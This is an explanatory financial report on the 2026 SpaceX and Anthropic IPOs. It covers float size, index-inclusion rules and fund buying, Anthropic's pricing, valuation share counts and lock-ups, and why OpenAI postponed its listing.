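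The price moved almost exactly as Pearkes predicted. It was highest when only about 5% of the company's shares could trade and investors had few ways to bet against the stock.

But at this valuation, SpaceX could hardly have avoided a small float. Selling 10% of the company would have raised about $177 billion, more than all US IPOs combined had raised in their record year. Even with its small float, SpaceX's offering was the largest sale of new shares that any company had attempted.

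The shortage of shares also cannot explain all the price movements. Between 6 August and 6 October, holders became free to sell about a billion more shares, yet the price rose by 50%.

Some critics also claimed that insiders would use the listing to cash out at an inflated price. SpaceX itself sold the shares in the offering, at $135 rather than $211. Most existing shareholders could not sell until August, when the stock was at about $115. Those who sold in September or early October did better but still missed the peak. Buyers who paid $135 and sold in the first week were best placed to profit from the shortage, including any friends and relatives of SpaceX executives who had received reserved shares.

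SpaceX could have eased the shortage sooner by letting employees and early investors sell some shares in June, which would have increased the float without SpaceX raising more money. Instead, it let them sell none for eight weeks. It had an ordinary reason to wait, since six-month lock-ups are common and investors dislike early selling by insiders. The shortage probably raised the price, but the evidence does not show that SpaceX intended this.

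The large allocation for individuals also drew criticism from Robin Wigglesworth of the Financial Times, who argued that when a company offers ordinary investors far more shares than usual, it is usually because professionals will not pay the price. Many professional analysts thought $135 was too high, but the stock opened 11% above that price, so SpaceX does not seem to have been short of buyers in June.

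Individuals often have to buy a popular new stock on the exchange, after institutions have made the first-day gain. SpaceX let many of them buy at the same price as institutions, and those who kept their shares have lost about 2%. People who bought on the exchange in the first few days did much worse. Rodney Comegys, chief investment officer of Vanguard Capital Management, had advised individuals to treat the IPO as speculation, not a long-term investment, WNYC reported.

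The case for giving individual investors wide access to shares at the offer price is fairly strong. With a smaller allocation, more of them would have bought on the exchange, at $150 or more. Letting insiders sell some of their shares in June would have done more to protect people who bought there, because it would have added sellers when demand was highest.

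## How index rules create buyers

An index fund copies a published list of companies, such as the S&P 500, and holds each one in the proportion the list gives it. Its manager promises investors the return of the index, less a small fee, and does not judge whether any share is cheap. When the index provider, the firm that runs the index, adds a company, every fund that copies the index has to buy its shares. SpaceX and Anthropic gained these buyers within weeks of listing, partly because several providers changed their rules in 2026.

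A new member joins an index at a closing price. If an index fund buys the stock at a different price, its return will differ from the index's, a gap called tracking error. Fund managers therefore place many of their orders for the last minutes of trading before the change. They buy even when the price is high, because the stock is added to the index at the same price. They pay for it by selling a little of everything else they hold.

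Morningstar both researches shares and runs indexes. Its analysts valued SpaceX at $63 a share, while its index business added the company on 18 June at about $184.

### Calculating a weight

Most large indexes weight each company by the value of its float:

Weight = (price × shares × float factor) ÷ (the sum of the same product for every member)

The float factor is the fraction of a company's shares that are in its float. On 18 June, SpaceX was worth $2.4 trillion and its float was worth $109.2 billion, which gives a float factor of 4.5%, according to Morningstar (2026). SpaceX entered the CRSP US Total Market Index, which covers almost the whole US stock market, at a weight of 0.15%. That implies a combined float of about $73 trillion for all the index's members.

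The table applies three methods to that index. CRSP uses the first, and the second is the limit Nasdaq sets for companies with a small float.

| Value counted | Amount | SpaceX's weight | Holding in a $50,000 fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Float only | $109 billion | 0.15% | $75 |
| Three times the float | $328 billion | 0.45% | About $225 |
| All shares | $2.4 trillion | 3.2% | About $1,600 |

In another published calculation, SpaceX made up about $57 of a $50,000 holding in a total-market fund, or 0.11%. The same float would have had that weight at a share price of about $140.

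### What changed in 2026

Nasdaq had the most direct commercial interest in faster entry. It runs both a stock exchange and the Nasdaq-100, an index of the 100 largest non-financial companies on that exchange. SpaceX reportedly made early entry to the index a condition of listing on the exchange. In its consultation, Nasdaq (2026) instead justified faster entry on the grounds that the index was meant to represent the largest companies but was missing large new ones.

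Previously, a company could join the index only at the annual reshuffle or as a replacement for another member, and at least 10% of its shares had to be available for public trading. Since 1 May, under Nasdaq's revised methodology (Nasdaq, 2026), a new company can join after 15 trading days if its total value ranks among the top 40 members. Nasdaq ranks the company after its seventh trading day and announces the result after the tenth.

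Nasdaq also dropped the 10% minimum float and introduced a multiplier. The Nasdaq-100 counts a company at its full listed value or three times the value of its float, whichever is lower. Some accounts still give the multiplier as five, which Nasdaq originally proposed.

Nasdaq called the multiplier more conservative than the old method, which counted any company with a float of at least 10% at its full listed value. This is true for a company with an 11% float, but not for SpaceX or Anthropic, which listed with floats of about 5% and 9% and would have had no weight under the old minimum.

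CRSP's five-day wait is part of a fast-track framework that dates to 2011, according to Morningstar, which now runs the CRSP indexes. Moneywise wrongly included the wait among the changes made for SpaceX's listing. The float test did change in April. The old test required a float of at least 12.5%, which SpaceX would not have met. The new one also admits companies with a smaller percentage float if those shares are worth a great deal.

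FTSE Russell used to add new listings quarterly. *Faster large-cap entry to the Russell*, by Yoshimoto and McCarthy, explains that on 26 May it began admitting any company large enough for its top 500 after the fifth day of trading. FTSE Russell kept its 5% minimum float, which SpaceX's offering narrowly missed, but it accepts a smaller one if the end of lock-ups will lift the float above 5% within 12 months.

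S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500, considered similar exceptions and rejected them. In April, it proposed exempting the largest companies from its profit test (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2026). It also asked whether to waive the 10% minimum float for them and cut the wait for new listings from 12 months to six. In June, it kept all three rules for the S&P 500, deciding that size alone did not justify an exception (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2026). It loosened the float test only for its total-market indexes.

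Nasdaq was competing for the SpaceX listing and S&P was not, but that cannot fully explain why they acted differently. Morningstar and FTSE Russell were not competing for the listing either, and both relaxed their rules. Their indexes are meant to cover nearly the whole market, so leaving out a $2 trillion company was harder for them to defend.

### When each company joins

| Index | Wait for a very large new listing | SpaceX | Anthropic |
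|---|---|---|---|
| CRSP US Total Market | 5 trading days | After the close on 18 June | Due after the close on 25 November |
| Russell 1000 | 5 trading days | After the close on 26 June | Expected after the close on 11 December |
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days | 7 July | 21 December |
| S&P 500 | 12 months, plus a profit test | June 2027 at the earliest | November 2027 at the earliest |

Anthropic's date for joining the CRSP index follows from the five-day rule, which Vanguard expected to apply (*Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight*, 2026). MSCI, whose indexes many international funds follow, was due to add Anthropic on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

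*SpaceX rises modestly ahead of Russell rebalance, Nasdaq entry next* (Randewich, 2026) reported on 26 June that SpaceX would join the Russell indexes after that day's close, two weeks after it listed. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) put the entry about a week after the debut. The later date follows from FTSE Russell's rules, which hold a fast entry until the next scheduled reshuffle if the two fall close together. Anthropic's entry to both the Russell 1000 and the Nasdaq-100 coincides with December reshuffles for the same reason.

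To enter the S&P 500, a company must have made a net profit in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. In June, analysts at Evercore ISI did not expect SpaceX to make an annual profit until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years* (2026). SpaceX's $4.4 billion third-quarter profit makes entry in 2027 more plausible. The test will be easier for Anthropic to pass once its convertible notes stop producing paper losses.

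### How much the funds bought

Scott Galloway had expected index funds to need $30 billion to $50 billion of SpaceX shares. The purchases around the first three entries were probably much smaller:

- Total-market funds: $2 trillion of assets × 0.15% = about $3 billion.
- Funds that track Russell indexes: more than $4 billion, according to Melissa Roberts, an analyst at Stephens.
- Funds that track the Nasdaq-100: $4.3 billion, according to J.P. Morgan.

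These three estimates of what funds needed to buy add up to about $11 billion, excluding funds that follow MSCI and other global indexes. The funds' actual purchases may have differed.

J.P. Morgan's figure may be too low. Nasdaq's (2026) guidance on the new rules uses the example of a company with a $60 billion float. Nasdaq would count it at $180 billion, which would have given it a weight of about 1% in March, so funds with $600 billion of assets would buy $6 billion of the stock. SpaceX's float was worth nearly $100 billion in late June, so by the same arithmetic the funds would buy almost $10 billion of its stock. Even so, the total would be about $17 billion, little more than half the low end of Galloway's range.

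The share price did not jump when the funds bought. SpaceX shares fell nearly 12% on the first trading day after the company joined the CRSP index, which was also the day it began selling bonds. On 26 June, when Russell funds had to buy, the shares rose 0.15%. Randewich reported that investors traded about $19 billion of SpaceX stock that day, almost half of it in the final minutes. That is about twice what the Russell funds needed, so other investors were trading heavily too. On 7 July, the day SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100, the shares were down about 1.8% before the market opened, according to Quartz (2026).

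Index demand could still have raised the price earlier. The entry dates were predictable, so traders could buy shares in the first days after the listing and sell them to the funds later. SpaceX reached its record close two days before the total-market funds bought. Traders preparing for index demand may have caused some of the rise to that record, but general enthusiasm for the stock would have had the same effect on the price.

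Forecasts for Anthropic are higher. The bank Berenberg expected index funds to buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in the first month, and the research firm Intropic estimated the purchases at 29% of the shares sold in the IPO, Business Standard reported.

*Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (Inquisitr, 2026) puts purchases of Anthropic shares by Nasdaq-100 funds alone at about $6 billion, while *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate of more than $12 billion. Nasdaq's method supports the higher estimate. The 1,127 million shares sold in the IPO were worth $136 billion on 3 December, and three times that is $409 billion, more than double the value in Nasdaq's $6 billion example. The purchases would be smaller if Nasdaq excluded shares held by strategic investors from the float.

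Anthropic's shares closed below their $83 offer price on 25 November, the day total-market funds were due to buy. By 3 December they had reached $121.04, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Nasdaq announced Anthropic's entry to the index after the market closed that day, but investors had known the likely date for weeks. Expected index buying may have contributed to the rally, but SpaceX's shares fell over the equivalent period after its own listing, so index demand does not reliably push a price up.

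### How weights grow when lock-ups end

As shares come out of lock-up and join the float, a company's index weight rises even if its share price does not, so index funds have to buy more of its shares.

SpaceX's staged lock-up had released up to 3.9 billion shares by late October, on top of the 639 million in the offering. If index providers counted all of them, the float would have grown from about 5% of the company to about 35%. At the 4 December price of $132, that float would be worth about $600 billion and make up roughly 0.8% of the total-market index. A $50,000 investment in a fund tracking that index would include about $400 of SpaceX stock, compared with $75 in June.

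Funds that copy the index hold about $2 trillion of a $73 trillion market, so they own about 2.7% of every member's float. They would need to buy the same percentage of the newly released shares, or about $14 billion worth, nearly five times what they bought in June. Galloway's total may eventually prove right, but the funds would be buying at a lower price and from holders with far more stock to sell.

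In the Nasdaq-100, each newly tradable share adds three shares' worth to a company's weight until the float, the stock available to trade, reaches a third of its listed stock. The company then counts at its full listed value, and releasing more shares does not raise its weight. Nasdaq updates the float only at quarterly reviews and does not count future releases. S&P can add the shares to its indexes in stages to make the purchases less disruptive.

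Anthropic's index weights could also rise soon because, according to EconoTimes, as many as 303 million restricted securities may become eligible for sale on 15 December.

### Did retirement savers overpay?

Many Americans save for retirement in employer-sponsored 401(k) accounts, which often hold index funds. The Pulse of NH's *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (2026) said that SpaceX would almost certainly end up in many of these accounts. Parekh compared the funds to geese force-fed for foie gras, since they had to buy regardless of price. CME Group's *The SpaceX Mega IPO* warned that a small float could push the price up just as the funds were forced to buy. Several individual investors made similar objections to Nasdaq, in nearly identical words.

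SpaceX's first six months support part of this complaint. By 4 December, the shares were 28% below the roughly $184 that total-market funds had paid and 14% below the $153.23 that Russell funds had paid.

A saver with $50,000 in a total-market fund held $75 of SpaceX through it and lost about $21, or 0.04% of the fund. Across $2 trillion of fund assets, the same percentage loss comes to about $850 million. The investors who sold to the funds avoided that loss. Critics can fairly object to that transfer, but it did not endanger anyone's retirement. Savers in Nasdaq-100 funds had more at stake, because the index has fewer members and can weight a company at up to three times the value of its float.

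Total-market funds that bought Anthropic on 25 November paid less than the offer price, and the shares they bought had gained more than 45% by 3 December. Waiting longer to buy would have spared savers a loss on SpaceX, but they would have missed this gain.

Research on past index additions also suggests that forced buying now has little effect on prices. *The Disappearing Index Effect*, by the economists Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon, found that when a stock joined the S&P 500, it gained an average of 7.4% more than the market in the 1990s but less than 1% more in the most recent ten years of data, even though index funds had grown enormously. One reason is that traders have become better at anticipating additions and supplying the shares. Another is that many new members move up from S&P's index of mid-sized companies, so funds that track that index sell as S&P 500 funds buy.

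Forced buying should matter more for SpaceX and Anthropic than for those companies. Neither was leaving a smaller index, so no index funds had to sell their shares. Most companies added to the S&P 500 have also traded for at least a year and have a much larger float. The flat price on 26 June fits Greenwood and Sammon's findings, but two recent listings are too few to show that the effect is small for companies like these.

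Savers who want to avoid new listings can choose an S&P 500 fund, if their retirement plan offers one, and will own neither company before 2027. But waiting can mean missing gains. Tesla traded for more than ten years before it passed S&P's profit test in 2020, so S&P 500 funds missed its rise over that decade. Yoshimoto and McCarthy argued for early entry on the same grounds, noting that Russell indexes had included some of the market's later winners over a decade before competing indexes did.

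## How Anthropic sold its shares

Anthropic gave investors a price range of $70 to $78, collected their orders, then raised the price to $83 and increased the number of shares. This is more usual than SpaceX's approach of naming a single price before its road show. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of stock to seven technology companies at that $83 price. Investors who paid the offer price were up 46% on 3 December, after two weeks in which the shares had traded between $73.85 and $123.18.

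### From June to November

Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion when it filed confidentially on 1 June, according to Quartz (2026), and private investors had just valued it at $965 billion.

SpaceX had let no employees or early investors sell shares in its offering. Over the summer, Anthropic worked on a plan to let existing shareholders sell some stock at the listing and considered longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Shareholders who can sell a little at once have less reason to object to a long wait to sell the rest. Existing holders eventually sold only 23.6 million shares, or 2.4% of the main offering.

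Anthropic published its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, with the price and number of shares still blank. Its accounts ran only to the end of June, and some commentators accused Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, since the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier and a prospectus requires carefully prepared accounts. On 2 November Anthropic added the third-quarter figures, which did show slower growth and an operating loss.

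Investors then sold AI shares after Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections on 3 November, because they feared stricter regulation, especially of data centers. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5% that week (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). Uncertainty about the leadership of Nvidia, the chipmaker that was about to invest in Anthropic, made investors more nervous.

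The sale also began with a mistake. On 9 November, an Anthropic representative emailed bankers a version of the paperwork offering about 866.7 million shares at $70 to $80, then wrote again to say the pricing figures were wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), a blog post about the filing, relayed a report that the company's outside lawyers had sent the wrong documents.

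Anthropic published the correct terms on 10 November, the first day the SEC's 15-day rule allowed a road show. It gave no date for the first trade, but Bloomberg expected trading to start before Thanksgiving (26 November). At the top of the range, the company would be worth $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that some news outlets had reported in September. According to the same filing, annualized revenue had reached about $81 billion at the end of October, up from roughly $71 billion in late September.

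### A larger sale at a higher price

Eight days later, Anthropic had raised almost every term. The first column is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026), and the second is from Anthropic's pricing announcement (2026).

| | 10 November | 18 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $70 to $78 | $83 | 6% above the top of the range |
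| Shares in the main offering | 825 million | 980 million | +19% |
| New shares from Anthropic | 801.4 million | 956.4 million | +19% |
| Shares from existing holders | 23.6 million | 23.6 million | None |
| Over-allotment option | 123.75 million | 147 million | +19% |
| Value of the main offering | $57.8 billion to $64.4 billion | $81.3 billion | 26% above the top of the range |

All 155 million shares added to the main offering were new, so the increase raised another $12.9 billion for Anthropic but did not let existing holders sell more of their own shares.

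Anthropic planned to sell up to a fifth of the shares on offer to individuals in the US and abroad if they ordered enough, EconoTimes reported. That would be 196 million shares, worth $16.3 billion. SpaceX had considered offering individuals up to $22.5 billion of shares, or 30% of a slightly smaller sale.

Press accounts described strong demand in general terms. The day before pricing, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* that the price was heading for the top of the range or higher. Inquisitr relayed a Wall Street Journal report that strong demand had pushed the price well beyond expectations.

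The change in terms is firmer evidence of demand. Selling more shares normally means accepting a lower price, but Anthropic sold 19% more than first planned, and at a higher price. However, it had set its price range cautiously during a sell-off, which made the range easier to exceed. The final price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, a quarter less than the valuation circulating two months earlier.

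The $1.5 trillion valuation was still 55% higher than the one at which private investors had bought shares in May, although about $118 billion of it was cash from the listing. Annualized revenue grew by 72% between the May and October figures, so public investors paid about 18.5 times annualized revenue, compared with about 20.5 times for the private investors.

### The $26 billion private placement

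In a private placement, a company sells shares to chosen buyers without registering the shares with the SEC for public sale. Anthropic's buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. They bought 313 million shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic.

Before they knew the share price, the seven companies had agreed to spend a fixed total of $26 billion, which would have bought 371 million shares at $70 each. Their stock carries no votes, but it generally converts to ordinary voting stock if they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer.

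Anthropic began its road show in a falling market, but it had already been promised this money if the IPO went ahead. The sum was 40% of the most it then hoped to raise from the public. Other investors could also see that seven large companies with inside knowledge of the AI industry would pay the same price as them.

However, those seven companies had another reason to invest. They all make chips or run cloud data centers, and Anthropic plans to spend part of its IPO proceeds on computing. Extra sales could more than offset a loss on Anthropic shares for Nvidia or Google, but not for a pension fund. The companies' purchase is therefore weaker evidence of the shares' value than an order of the same size from ordinary investors would be. At the 3 December price, they had a paper gain of about $11.9 billion.

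### The record, like for like

Reports of how much Anthropic raised range from $79 billion to $119.5 billion. Some writers counted only the company's own proceeds, and others added the over-allotment shares, the private placement or both. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives $107.3 billion, which is the main offering plus the private placement. Comparing that total with SpaceX's $75 billion exaggerates the difference, because it includes the shares that the seven companies bought outside the public offering.

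| Before fees | SpaceX | Anthropic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main offering | $75.0 billion | $81.3 billion | +8% |
| Main offering, company's share only | $75.0 billion | $79.4 billion | +6% |
| With over-allotment shares | $86.3 billion | $93.5 billion | +8% |
| With over-allotment shares, company's share only | $86.3 billion | $91.6 billion | +6% |

Anthropic holds the record on every measure listed. It also sold a larger fraction of its outstanding shares than SpaceX did, about 9% compared with 5%. It received about $117.6 billion, including the private placement.

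### The first day

Before trading began, unofficial "grey market" bets on the share price implied a gain of 27%. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, compared with 11% for SpaceX. They reached $115.10 but fell close to $97 within about half an hour, EconoTimes reported, and closed at $97.17.

The wider market also reversed. Constantin reported that the Nasdaq Composite was up more than 1% after Anthropic opened but ended the day down 2.3%. The main US indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about the outlook for AI, according to Stan. Anthropic's first-day return of 17% was strong in a falling market.

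Anthropic's first-day rise was also close to SpaceX's 19%. Buyers in the main offering gained about $13.9 billion that day, or $16.0 billion with the over-allotment shares, compared with $14.4 billion and $16.6 billion for SpaceX. Buyers in the private placement gained another $4.4 billion. The two companies gave up similar amounts even though only Anthropic had let investors' orders influence its price. Both may have wanted the price to rise on the first day, since a fall would have embarrassed them and angered their new investors.

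### The missing support

The banks had until 18 December to use their over-allotment option. They exercised it in full by 20 November, so Anthropic received another $12.2 billion when the offering closed.

The shares fell below $83 the following week. If the banks had still owed 147 million shares, they could have saved up to $9.15 a share by buying them on the exchange, and their purchases would have slowed the fall.

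The banks could not have held the price at $83 for long against determined sellers, and it recovered without them. By 12:17 pm on the first day, investors had already traded 312 million shares, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*. That is more than twice the number the banks would have needed to buy.

### The price up to early December

| Date | Price | Compared with $83 |
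|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | +6% |
| Following week, low | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December | $121.04 | +46% |

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the close on 20 November, and AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a summary of news reports, gives the low and the 30 November close. On 3 December, the shares reached a record of $123.18 during trading, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Investors who had bought at the opening price of $111.50 and kept their shares then had a gain for the first time since the first day, of about 9% at the $121.04 price.

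No single announcement explains the shares' 64% rise from their low. AiSeek noted that Anthropic had fallen with other technology stocks in the preceding weeks, so part of the rebound may have been a recovery from that sell-off. The shares rose almost 16% on 30 November, their second daily gain in a row of more than 10%. Index funds had begun to buy by then, and traders knew that Nasdaq-100 funds would probably have to follow in December.

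Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, reported that optimists also pointed to analysts' opinions, pricing models and the coming launch of futures on the stock. These are weak reasons for confidence, because SpaceX's shares fell below their offer price within days of 17 banks publishing price targets far above it, and futures let traders bet on a fall as easily as on a rise. Moadel noted that Anthropic's shares had already dropped below $100 once, and thought that insider sales could determine whether they did so again.

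### Why the valuations differ

Over the nine days ending with Anthropic's first day of trading, news outlets' estimates of its value ranged from $1.02 trillion to more than $2 trillion. The share price changed during that time, but the estimates differed even for the same range of $70 to $78 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (2026) gave $1.02 trillion, ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) gave $1.3 trillion, and Nolan gave up to $1.4 trillion.

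Most of the disagreement comes from the number of shares. Bot Mutiny took two counts from the 10 November filing, and a third follows from the reported valuation:

- Shares outstanding after the offering: 13.09 billion.
- The same, plus employees' options and stock awards: 15.93 billion.
- Shares implied by a fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion: $1.5 trillion ÷ $83 = about 18 billion.

Multiplying each count by the price at different moments reproduces nearly all the published figures.

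| Price | 13.09 billion shares | 15.93 billion shares | 18 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $78, top of the range | $1.02 trillion | $1.24 trillion | $1.40 trillion |
| $83, offer price | $1.09 trillion | $1.32 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| $97.17, first close | $1.27 trillion | $1.55 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| $111.50, first trade | $1.46 trillion | $1.78 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| $121.04, 3 December | $1.58 trillion | $1.93 trillion | $2.18 trillion |

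At the offer price, Anthropic was therefore worth $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion if shares that do not exist yet are included. The claim of more than $2 trillion multiplies the largest share count by the price of the first trade. ABC News may have used $74, the middle of the price range, since 18 billion shares at that price come to $1.33 trillion.

The two smaller counts predate the final terms. The enlarged sale and the over-allotment added 302 million shares, which raises the values in the first two columns by about 2%. Bot Mutiny could not confirm whether the filing's total included the private placement. The rest of the gap to 18 billion may be convertible securities or shares reserved for future staff awards.

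On the first day of trading, Google Finance showed a market value of $1.27 trillion for Anthropic but listed only 7.58 billion shares. At the $96 price on the same page, those shares were worth about $728 billion. The share count probably covers only one of Anthropic's several classes of stock.

The choice of share count also affects the comparison with SpaceX. Oreskovic ranked Anthropic's $1.5 trillion second among all IPOs, behind SpaceX's $1.77 trillion, but SpaceX's figure counts only existing shares. On that basis Anthropic was worth $1.09 trillion, which still ranks second but is about 61% of SpaceX's value at its listing rather than 85%.

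### Who gained

Oreskovic reported that the listing would make billionaires of many employees and early investors, and especially of the seven founders. Most of this wealth is in unsold shares. The holders who sold in the offering received about $2 billion in total for shares that would have been worth $2.9 billion on 3 December.

The options and stock awards in Bot Mutiny's count cover 2.85 billion shares. At the offer price, these shares were worth $236 billion, before subtracting what employees must pay to exercise their options. Google Finance lists about 5,000 employees, so the average is roughly $47 million per employee. Early employees probably hold far more than recent ones, and some of the awards may belong to people who have left. The total excludes shares that employees already own.

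Dina reported that Amazon and Google would together own more than a quarter of Anthropic. A quarter of the outstanding shares was worth about $270 billion at the offer price. Part of Amazon's stake came from its convertible notes.

Charities benefit as well, because Anthropic matches its employees' donations. Those that receive stock gain or lose with other shareholders until they sell it.

### The lock-up

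Insiders still have billions of shares under lock-up, and MarketWatch warned that the extra supply could lower the price over the next year. Investors bought 1.13 billion shares in the IPO, about one-twelfth of the total, but the founders and large corporate holders may keep many of the rest.

As many as 303 million restricted securities may become eligible for sale on 15 December, less than four weeks after the listing, which could be the first big test of demand for the shares. They equal 27% of the number of shares sold in the IPO. At the 3 December price they are worth about $37 billion, roughly three times the highest estimate of what Nasdaq-100 funds will buy the following week.

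SpaceX's first release came eight weeks after its listing and was about three times as large as Anthropic's. Anthropic's smaller release should be easier for the market to absorb, but its holders have more reason to sell, since their shares would be 46% above the offer price, while SpaceX was trading below its offer price in August.

### Senator Warren's warning

In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned Dario Amodei in a letter that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. Stan cited The Guardian for the warning and mentioned no reply from Anthropic.

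She was right about volatility, at least in the stock itself, which rose by two thirds from its low to its high within its first two weeks. The evidence that the shares posed a wider danger is weaker. At $73.85 a share, IPO buyers had together lost about $10 billion on paper. Earlier in November, before Anthropic went public, the sell-off in AI shares had cut the Nasdaq's value by nearly $2.5 trillion in a single session.

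Debt is a more plausible source of trouble. Some of Anthropic's suppliers plan to borrow against its promises to pay for computing power, and their lenders could lose money if Anthropic didn't pay. But Anthropic made many of those promises before it listed, and the cash it raised in the listing makes a default less likely in the next year or two. As a listed company, it must also publish accounts that lenders can check. Warren will have more opportunity to press the matter from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress.

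## Why OpenAI postponed its listing

The three public explanations for OpenAI's delay are volatile technology shares, Altman's wish for a valuation of at least $1 trillion, and alarm about AI safety. The first two fit the dates better, because OpenAI was leaning toward a 2027 listing more than two months before the events Altman cited when he spoke of safety. It could wait because private investors had promised it $122 billion in March.

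### How the date moved

In May, press reports suggested that OpenAI might list as early as September. But when the company announced its confidential filing on 8 June, it warned that a listing "may be a while".

On 25 June, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning toward listing in 2027, and the next day Bloomberg reported that it might list after Anthropic. Dina noted that OpenAI had not yet held any early meetings with investors. SpaceX had planned such meetings for about two months before its debut, so a September listing was already becoming difficult for OpenAI.

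In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports her remarks, which CNBC obtained. On 11 September, Altman told Fortune that he "would say not 2026" for the listing. This was the first on-the-record confirmation, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026).

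On 1 December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now expected to list in the first half of 2027. OpenAI had been leaning toward 2027 since June, so the report mostly narrowed the date. Some outlets nevertheless presented it as a new postponement, and EconoTimes contrasted it with an earlier expectation of 2026.

### Volatile shares and the $1 trillion target

OpenAI's advisers warned in June that volatile technology stocks could make individual investors less enthusiastic about its IPO, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report. Their enthusiasm mattered because these listings offered individuals more shares than usual.

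SpaceX's shares fell almost 12% on 22 June, three days before the report, though they were still well above their offer price. The timing is consistent with the fall having worried the advisers, but their reported warning was about technology stocks in general, so SpaceX's fall may have been only part of their concern.

Market conditions do less to explain the September postponement. SpaceX's shares rose by about a third between early August and 8 September, three days before Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". Anthropic listed in November, during a much worse sell-off, and still priced its shares above its proposed range.

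The same June reports said that Altman was pressing the advisers to seek a valuation of $1 trillion, 17% more than the $852 billion at which OpenAI had raised money in March. He had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price. A company that wants a higher price than investors will pay has a reason to wait, particularly if its revenue is growing quickly.

By mid-September, however, investors were offering to buy shares privately at a valuation of $1.2 trillion. The $1 trillion target can help explain the decision in June, but not why OpenAI stayed private after investors had offered more. Altman's target may have risen too. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI now believed it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. OpenAI also might not have been able to sell a far larger number of shares to the public at the valuation a few private investors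 had offered.

### What Altman said about safety

Altman told Fortune that it was the wrong time to list "given everything happening with safety". Earlier that week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic and announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Calls to slow AI development followed.

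Altman said OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and on how companies and governments could cooperate. He said OpenAI would list when the business was ready and when the company was ready for "what the moment is like in society with this technology".

Fortune's headline said that "markets aren't the culprit", but Altman did not discuss markets in the answers quoted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). He said only that OpenAI felt no pressure to list. Garfinkle thought the safety fears were legitimate but wondered whether it was easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns.

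OpenAI already preferred a 2027 listing in June, and Friar announced that preference in August, so Coxon's resignation cannot have caused it. The resignation could have persuaded Altman to rule out the earlier listing that Friar had left open with the words "or sooner". A company trying to sell shares that week would have faced hard questions about new regulation, so safety could also have been a commercial reason to wait.

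Anthropic faced the same alarm, which had begun with one of its own employees, but it listed ten weeks later. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's debut, an interviewer at the DealBook Summit asked Altman why he had thought it unwise for OpenAI to list. He replied that OpenAI planned to go public at some point but gave no timetable, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓* (2026), a Chinese news report.

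财联社's *奥特曼：OpenAI也计划上市，很难想象黄仁勋会缺席AI行业* (2026) reported that, at the same event, Altman predicted further difficult periods over safety requirements for a long time. If he is right, the first half of 2027 may be no calmer than September 2026. OpenAI has not said publicly what would have to change for it to consider the timing suitable.

### The accounts

OpenAI also had a financial reason to wait, though only circumstantial evidence links it to the delay. In the second quarter, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue and made a small operating profit, while OpenAI's losses widened. CNBC reported in August that investors wanted a clearer view of OpenAI's finances before it listed, and that some were nervous about a series of executive departures. If OpenAI had published a prospectus that autumn, investors could have compared it directly with Anthropic's.

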